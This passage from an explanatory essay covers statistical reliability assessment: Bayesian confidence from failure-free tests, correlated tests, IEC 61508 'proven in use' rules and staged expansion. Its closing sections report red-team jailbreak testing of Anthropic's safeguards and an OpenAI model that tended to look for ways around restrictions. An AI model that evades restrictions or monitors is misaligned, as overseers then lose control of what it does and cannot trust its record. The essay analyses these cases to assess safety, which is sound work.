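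Salako and Muhammad also calculate how many extra trials this caution requires. To be 99% confident that the next 46 trials will be clean, an assessor who starts from the uniform prior needs 4,602 clean trials. A more cautious assessor might accept only the total probability that this prior gives to each of three broad ranges of failure rate, and assume the worst within each range. In one of their examples, this assessor needs 46,861 clean trials. If one trial fails along the way, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

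Their comparison builds on 1997 work by Littlewood and Wright that applies directly to fixes. Suppose a planned test of 4,602 trials ends with a failure on trial 1,000, and engineers repair the fault. If they discard the record and start again, they need 4,602 clean trials, the same number as for a system that has never failed. It is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. Under the uniform prior, that takes 8,229 more clean trials.

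### When more clean tests lower confidence

The calculations so far treat trials as independent. Testers often have reason to doubt this, because the inputs that cause failures may come in clusters, or a whole series of tests may be too easy. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined how much a slight doubt about independence matters. Their example is a nuclear reactor safety system that should fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. The assessor assigns a 5% chance that results cluster, so that one success makes another more likely, and a 5% chance that they tend to alternate.

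At first, conservative confidence that the system meets its target rises almost as quickly as it would with independent tests. But as failure-free tests continue, that confidence levels off and then falls towards zero.

The fall is due entirely to clustering. In the extreme case, a system either passes every test in a series or fails every one. If its failure rate is just above one in 10,000, it has a 99.99% chance of passing them all, whether there are ten tests or ten million. Similarly, if a bathroom scale shows exactly the same weight every morning for a week, that suggests the dieter's weight is steady, but if it does so for a year, the scale is probably stuck.

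A simplified calculation reproduces the rise and the fall. Suppose an assessor gives 75% to a good system that fails once in 100,000 trials, 20% to a bad one that fails once in 10,000, and 5% to a bad one whose tests would all come out clean anyway. The last column replaces the good system with one that has no fault:

| Clean tests | Confidence in the target, if the good system fails once in 100,000 trials | Confidence in the target, if the good system has no fault |
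|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 86% |
| 35,000 | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | under 0.1% | 94% |

The early tests mostly count against the ordinary bad system, so confidence rises. By a million tests, the good system has become implausible too, since it would get that far without a failure only about once in 22,000 attempts. Tests that cannot reveal a failure and a system with no fault would both produce a clean record every time, so in the last column the odds between these two explanations stay at 75 to 5 however long the testing continues.

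Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found the same pattern for an assessor who is 70% confident that the system contains no fault. As clean tests accumulate, this assessor's conservative confidence never falls, and it rises towards a limit of almost exactly $q/(q+c)$, where $c$ is the probability that results cluster.

This is consistent with the earlier point that a quiet period is not in itself a sign of danger. A clean test never favours a bad system over a faultless one, but it can favour a bad system with uninformative tests over a good but imperfect one, because the imperfect one should have failed by now. The decline in confidence means that the assessor's stated beliefs no longer rule out a bad system with uninformative tests, not that the system is getting worse.

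A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. In one case with 100,000 tests and no failures, Salako and Zhao get a 99% upper bound of 4.7 failures per 100,000 trials if the tests are certain to be independent and even a good system is imperfect. A 0.35% chance of clustering raises the bound to one failure in ten trials.

More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem. The assessor has to show that the tests are hard enough and that somebody would notice a failure, for instance by planting known failures. If such checks reduce the 5% in the table to 0.5%, the limit in the last column rises from 94% to 99%.

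A few real failures can also help show that a system meets its target. A failure among many successes rules out the possibility that the system either passes every test or fails every test. After many more clean trials, confidence can approach certainty, unless the assessor strongly suspected clustering at the start. A recurrence can therefore prove that the cause is still there while making it easier to show that failures are rare.

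### Confidence without proof

A clean record cannot prove that the cause is gone, but confidence can come close to certainty if the prior, like Jeffreys's, gives some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. The record cannot justify that probability, because a rare enough fault would produce the same record. The justification has to come from knowledge of the cause and the change, and from the history of similar fixes.

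A sceptic can object that such a prior is unjustified. Zero is one of infinitely many possible failure rates, and inspection cannot distinguish it from a rate of one in a trillion. The history of similar fixes is also unreliable evidence, because a fix counted as successful is often one that has not failed yet.

But many faults are either present or absent, such as a wire connected to the wrong terminal or a mistaken line in a program. Once the fault is gone, the failure rate from that fault is zero, so it makes sense to give zero a probability of its own. Giving it none means being certain that every repair leaves some chance of the old failure, and that the failure will eventually return if people use the system for long enough.

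This reply is convincing for a simple component with a known fault, but much less so for a system that learned its behaviour from data. Salako and Zhao accept that some reactor protection systems might have no faults, but do not expect the same of self-driving cars. The case that the chance of failure is zero is also weak for a retrained language model. It usually picks each word at random from many candidates, most of them very improbable, so training can make a dangerous answer extremely rare without making it impossible.

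Revoking a stolen password is different, because no person or AI agent can use that password again. But closing one route may leave another open, as happened with OpenAI's package server, so the overall failure rate can be well above zero even when it is justified to put the rate from one cause at zero.

The sceptic is right that $q$ remains a judgement, and two competent engineers might put it at 50% and 90%. The chance that the next stretch will be as clean as the last is then at least 83% for the first engineer and at least 97% for the second. If those two figures would lead to different decisions about restoring full service, the engineers will probably learn more by investigating the cause than by waiting a few more weeks.

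## How far the record carries over to new versions and wider use

A period without recurrence is evidence about one version of a system, in one setting, with one group of users. The decision that follows is usually about a different version, setting or group, such as the next software release, a second city, or the general public instead of a few hundred staff.

In the formula $p=\sum_i q_if_i$, new surroundings or new users change how often each situation arises (the shares $q_i$). A new version changes the chance of failure in each situation ($f_i$). A wider release often changes both, because companies tend to update a system before they offer it to more people.

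### "Proven in use"

Safety engineers have had formal rules for this problem since the 1990s. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems with a safety function, such as closing a valve when a tank overheats. It normally requires developers to follow prescribed methods, but it allows an older component that is "proven in use".

The idea that a good record carries over to new uses appeals to owners of old software. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls a review for the US nuclear regulator. A company had argued that its software was suitable for new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure.

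The standard asks for much more than a long clean record. IEC (1999), the final draft of one part of the first edition, sets these conditions:

- The component has a clearly restricted function, and the record covers one specific configuration of it.
- The users detected and formally recorded every failure.
- The old conditions of use were the same as the new ones or "sufficiently close", including the environment, the connected systems and the people involved. If anything differs, analysis and testing must show that hidden faults are still unlikely enough.
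- The operating hours support the claimed failure rate with at least 70% confidence, and a unit that has run for less than a year adds nothing to the total.

The 70% confidence level is lenient. It replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 1.2, so a claim of less than one failure in 100,000 hours takes 120,000 clean hours instead of 300,000. The one-year minimum is stricter than it looks. Ten thousand units running for a week produce 1.7 million hours, but a fault that takes months of continuous running to appear would not show up in that week.

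The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) adds that users need records of every firmware revision and stay responsible even if a supplier does the assessment. A system that uses a component with a good record must still respond properly when it detects a fault, according to Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, which reproduces a summary from the standard's publisher. For software, IEC (2016) provides for proven-in-use claims only at the two lowest of the standard's four safety levels.

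OpenAI's weeks without a recurrence and Waymo's months without one would not count under these conditions. Both periods were shorter than a year, and OpenAI kept adjusting its safeguards during those weeks.

### Half a million clean hours

Some specialists consider even these conditions too loose. In *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, Ladkin (2013) imagines a supplier whose temperature sensors have run for more than half a million hours without a dangerous failure. A new customer needs a rate below one such failure per 100,000 hours, and the record supports that rate with 99% confidence.

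In the old plants, extreme heat was an emergency, so operators shut everything down and the sensor's software restarted. The new plant routinely reaches extreme heat for a few hours a day. Its sensors also contain a new chip. The supplier has carefully shown that the chip is equivalent to the old one, but it reports more errors in the heat. Without a restart, the errors overflow the memory set aside for logging them. The sensor then fails about once every two weeks, roughly 300 times the permitted rate.

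*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) concludes that for a record to carry over, the mix of inputs in the new use must be *identical* to the old one, not just "sufficiently close", and failure detection must be perfect. One of its examples is software with a maintenance mode that switches off its normal function. Users of the old system never entered the combination of inputs that activates this mode. If that combination occasionally occurs in the new use, the software will fail each time it does, even though the two mixes of inputs differ only in that combination.

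A condition that never varied in the old use can also go unnoticed. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who was sure a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working.

Taken literally, their requirement would rule out almost every claim. They say so about operating systems, where the relevant input is everything that happens between start-up and shutdown, and the same sequence hardly ever occurs twice. But the inputs need to be identical only for the old bound to carry over unchanged. If no situation is more than $r$ times as common in the new use as in the old, no term $q_if_i$ grows by more than a factor of $r$, so the new failure rate is at most $r$ times the old one.

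Suppose extreme heat made up one hour in 1,000 at the old plants but makes up four hours a day at the new one, about 170 times as much. The old bound of one failure in 170,000 hours then becomes one in 1,000. The customer would have seen the risk from that bound, but the sensor actually fails about once in 340 hours. Even the corrected bound is too low because the old plants' record includes neither extreme heat *without a restart* nor the new chip.

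The correction therefore depends on dividing use into the right situations. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for machine-learning components in cars, keeps a separate failure probability for each situation, so an assessor can reuse the same evidence when the mix of situations changes. The method can't provide evidence about a situation that nobody has listed.

The best-known real case of a record not carrying over is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The rocket was lost less than a minute after launch. In the mailing-list discussion *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, one engineer points out that the software's inputs on Ariane 5 did not overlap at all with those on Ariane 4. The earlier flights were therefore no evidence of how the software would behave under Ariane 5's conditions.

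### Replacing a system with a better one

Engineers usually have reasons to think a change is an improvement. If they are certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, the old bound applies to it too. It is harder to know what to do when they are only fairly sure.

Suppose that, after a long clean record, an assessor is 95% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. The new system can miss that target only if at least one of these beliefs is wrong. The chance of that is at most 15% (5% plus 10%), so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new system meets it. A longer record for the old system could raise the 95% towards 100%, but the assessor would still be only 90% sure that the new system is no worse, so this argument can't guarantee more than 90% confidence.

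Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao used conservative Bayesian inference to study this problem in a 2020 paper on replacing software with a version that its owners believe to be better. But the 90% may depend on the old record, because the better the old system turns out to be, the harder it is for the new one to match.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a similar method when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The assessor makes three assumptions before seeing any driving:

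1. There is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most one winter scenario in 10,000.
2. There is an 80% chance that the same is true in summer.
3. There is a 90% chance that the summer failure rate is no higher than the winter one. (Difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.)

The assessor wants to know whether the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 clean summer scenarios, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues put the conservative confidence in that claim at 0.844. Another 1,000 clean winter scenarios would raise it to about 0.899, and further winter driving would add very little. They estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, which is a plausible compromise between reusing the winter record in full and discarding it.

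However, the figures look too high for the stated assumptions. A conservative confidence has to hold for every assessor whose beliefs fit them, including one with these beliefs:

| Probability before any driving | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | zero | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | the same as in winter |
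| 10% | fails every time | 1 in 10,000 |

By Bayes' rule, this assessor should be 83% confident after the 200 summer scenarios and 85% confident once the 1,000 winter ones are added. The guaranteed figures therefore cannot be 84% and 90%. No published proof is available, so an unstated assumption may explain the difference.

With these beliefs, confidence drops to about 5% after 50,000 clean winter scenarios instead of leveling off. By then, a winter failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has become implausible, which leaves mainly the possibility in the second row, where the fix works perfectly in winter but badly in summer.

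The three assumptions don't rule out that a car which never fails in winter is likely to fail in summer. Few people would believe this, and a realistic assessor may well end up near 90%. But to use a long record safely, the assessor also has to say how likely the new setting is to be worse *if the old one proves very safe*.

### Expanding in stages

A system's operator can also expand its use gradually as the record grows. In the aircraft example from Rushby and colleagues, each six months without a failure supports flying a larger fleet for the next six.

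Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini later worked out a formal version for self-driving cars. Salako and Muhammad describe it as "confidence bootstrapping", in which each stage of deployment depends on a conservative prediction for a limited future period. Restricting early use reduces the harm a bad system can do while evidence accumulates.

Suppose a developer has fixed a failure, has 1,000 clean test sessions, and wants to reach a total of about a million. The developer is 70% sure that the fix removed the fault entirely and makes no claim about how often the system would fail otherwise. The table compares four schedules, using the conservative prediction formula from the previous section:

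| Length of each stage | Stages needed | Minimum chance that the next stage is clean | Failures in the next stage that the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the record so far | 73 | 99% | 0.3 |
| Equal to the record so far | 10 | 91% | 3 |
| Ten times the record so far | 3 | 77% | 30 |
| Everything at once | 1 | 70% | 3,000 |

The last column multiplies the rule-of-three bound by the length of the stage. It depends only on how fast the developer expands, so readers who doubt the 70% figure can use it as a check.

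With the second schedule, the developer would allow 1,000 more sessions, then 2,000, then 4,000. The chance that all ten stages are clean is at least 70%. This is higher than the 39% from multiplying ten 91% chances together, because a hidden failure rate that is the worst case for the first stage would almost certainly have caused a failure before the tenth.

Expanding use in stages does little to change whether a remaining fault will eventually cause a failure. It lets the developer stop after one failure instead of thousands, but only if somebody notices that failure before the next stage begins. If failures take two months on average to be noticed, use that doubles every week will have grown far beyond the safe stage by the time anyone learns of a problem.

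The calculation also assumes that each stage has the same mix of situations as the last. Staff who test a product know its weaknesses, and early customers may be unusually patient. One precaution is to include some of the next group of users in every stage. If 400 of 4,000 sessions come from the general public and none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for the public is 0.75%. That bound is weak, but it is available before the public accounts for most of the use.

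### One recurrence during the expansion

Suppose the system fails on session 10,000, after 9,999 clean ones. The upper bound on its failure rate rises modestly, from 3 to 4.7 in 10,000. But the predictions in the table depended on a 70% belief that the fault was gone, and the failure shows that it was still there.

After a single recurrence, the developer could fall back on the uniform prior. If nobody changes the system, the chance that another 10,000 sessions are clean is only about 25%. To keep the 91% chance of a clean stage, the next stage should have fewer than 500 sessions, about a twentieth of what the schedule would otherwise have allowed.

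When a developer makes a new fix, the resulting version needs its own estimate of whether the fault is gone. The earlier record cannot support that estimate by itself, because it comes from a version that failed. Ladkin describes a supplier in this position after it repaired a sensor's logging software, and he calls the previous version "disproven in use".

Martyn (2013), another contributor to the mailing-list discussion, proposed a rule for such cases. After a failure or a change, the owner reconsiders whether the safety argument still holds. If it doesn't, the owner has to either show by other means that the system is safe or take it out of service. Under this rule, the owner bears the risk of a wrong "proven in use" claim and so has a reason to investigate a recurrence before resuming the schedule.

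### When people are trying to cause the failure

These schedules are much less reliable if somebody is trying to make the system fail. Early in 2025, Anthropic reported that invited testers had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype safeguard without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Anthropic then opened a revised version to the public. Within about a week, after an estimated 3,700 hours of attempts, four people had got through all eight levels of the test, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

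The revision makes it hard to compare the two tests. The prototype had refused too many harmless requests, and a safeguard that refuses fewer of them may also be easier to get past. But even without the revision, the result would not have been surprising. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, 3,000 hours without a failure give only a 45% chance of another 3,700 without one.

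The hours also differed in kind, because a second group of attackers brings ideas that the first did not have, and attackers learn from one another's attempts. Once one attacker succeeds, others can copy the method, so the failure rate can go from nearly zero to as high as the attackers choose. A bound such as one break per 1,000 hours of attack is therefore useful only as a rough guide to how long the first break might take.

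In January 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers had spent about 1,700 hours on its next version without finding a universal jailbreak, although they did find one serious weakness. By hours alone, this record is weaker than the prototype's before the public test. Evidence that the new version is stronger has to come from its design and from comparing both versions under the same attacks.

### A new model every few months

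Developers often replace or retrain AI models before a long record can accumulate. Suppose a model's total use starts at 1,000 sessions and doubles every two weeks. After three months it reaches 64,000 sessions, which, with no recurrence, gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 21,000 sessions. If developers replace the model every three months and the count starts over on the same schedule, no single model's record will support a much lower bound.

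Some of the predecessor's record carries over. It shows which situations users create and how often, though users may give a more capable model longer and harder tasks. It also provides incidents to replay on the new model and a history of how often the developer's fixes still worked after retraining.

A clean record is much weaker evidence about a new model than about the one that produced it. Retraining can change a model's responses in situations nobody meant to affect. A clean record from OpenAI's earlier models, for example, would have been misleading about its long-running model, which tended to look for ways around restrictions. But the previous model's rates of misbehaviour predicted GPT-5.4's about as well overall as OpenAI's simulations did. The old rates are a reasonable first guess for familiar, measurable failures, but the developer still has to check them against the new model.

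Replaying old incidents is an easy way to check whether a fix has survived retraining. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that it has, and that without the fix the model would fail in 20% of replays. Fourteen clean replays would lower the probability that the fix is gone from 10% to about 0.5%. If retraining might instead have weakened the fix, so that the model fails in 2% of replays, 14 clean replays would lower the probability of that only to about 8%, and it would take about 150 to reach 0.5%.

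More of the record carries over to a new model if the developer keeps the safeguards separate from the model. Ladkin's supplier could reuse its evidence about the sensor's main software after replacing the logging software, because analysis showed that the two did not interfere with each other. Retraining doesn't keep the parts of a model separate in this way, but an access control or a monitor outside the model can stay the same from one model to the next. The developer still has to repeat the tests in which a model tries to get past the safeguard, because a new model may try things that the old one never did.
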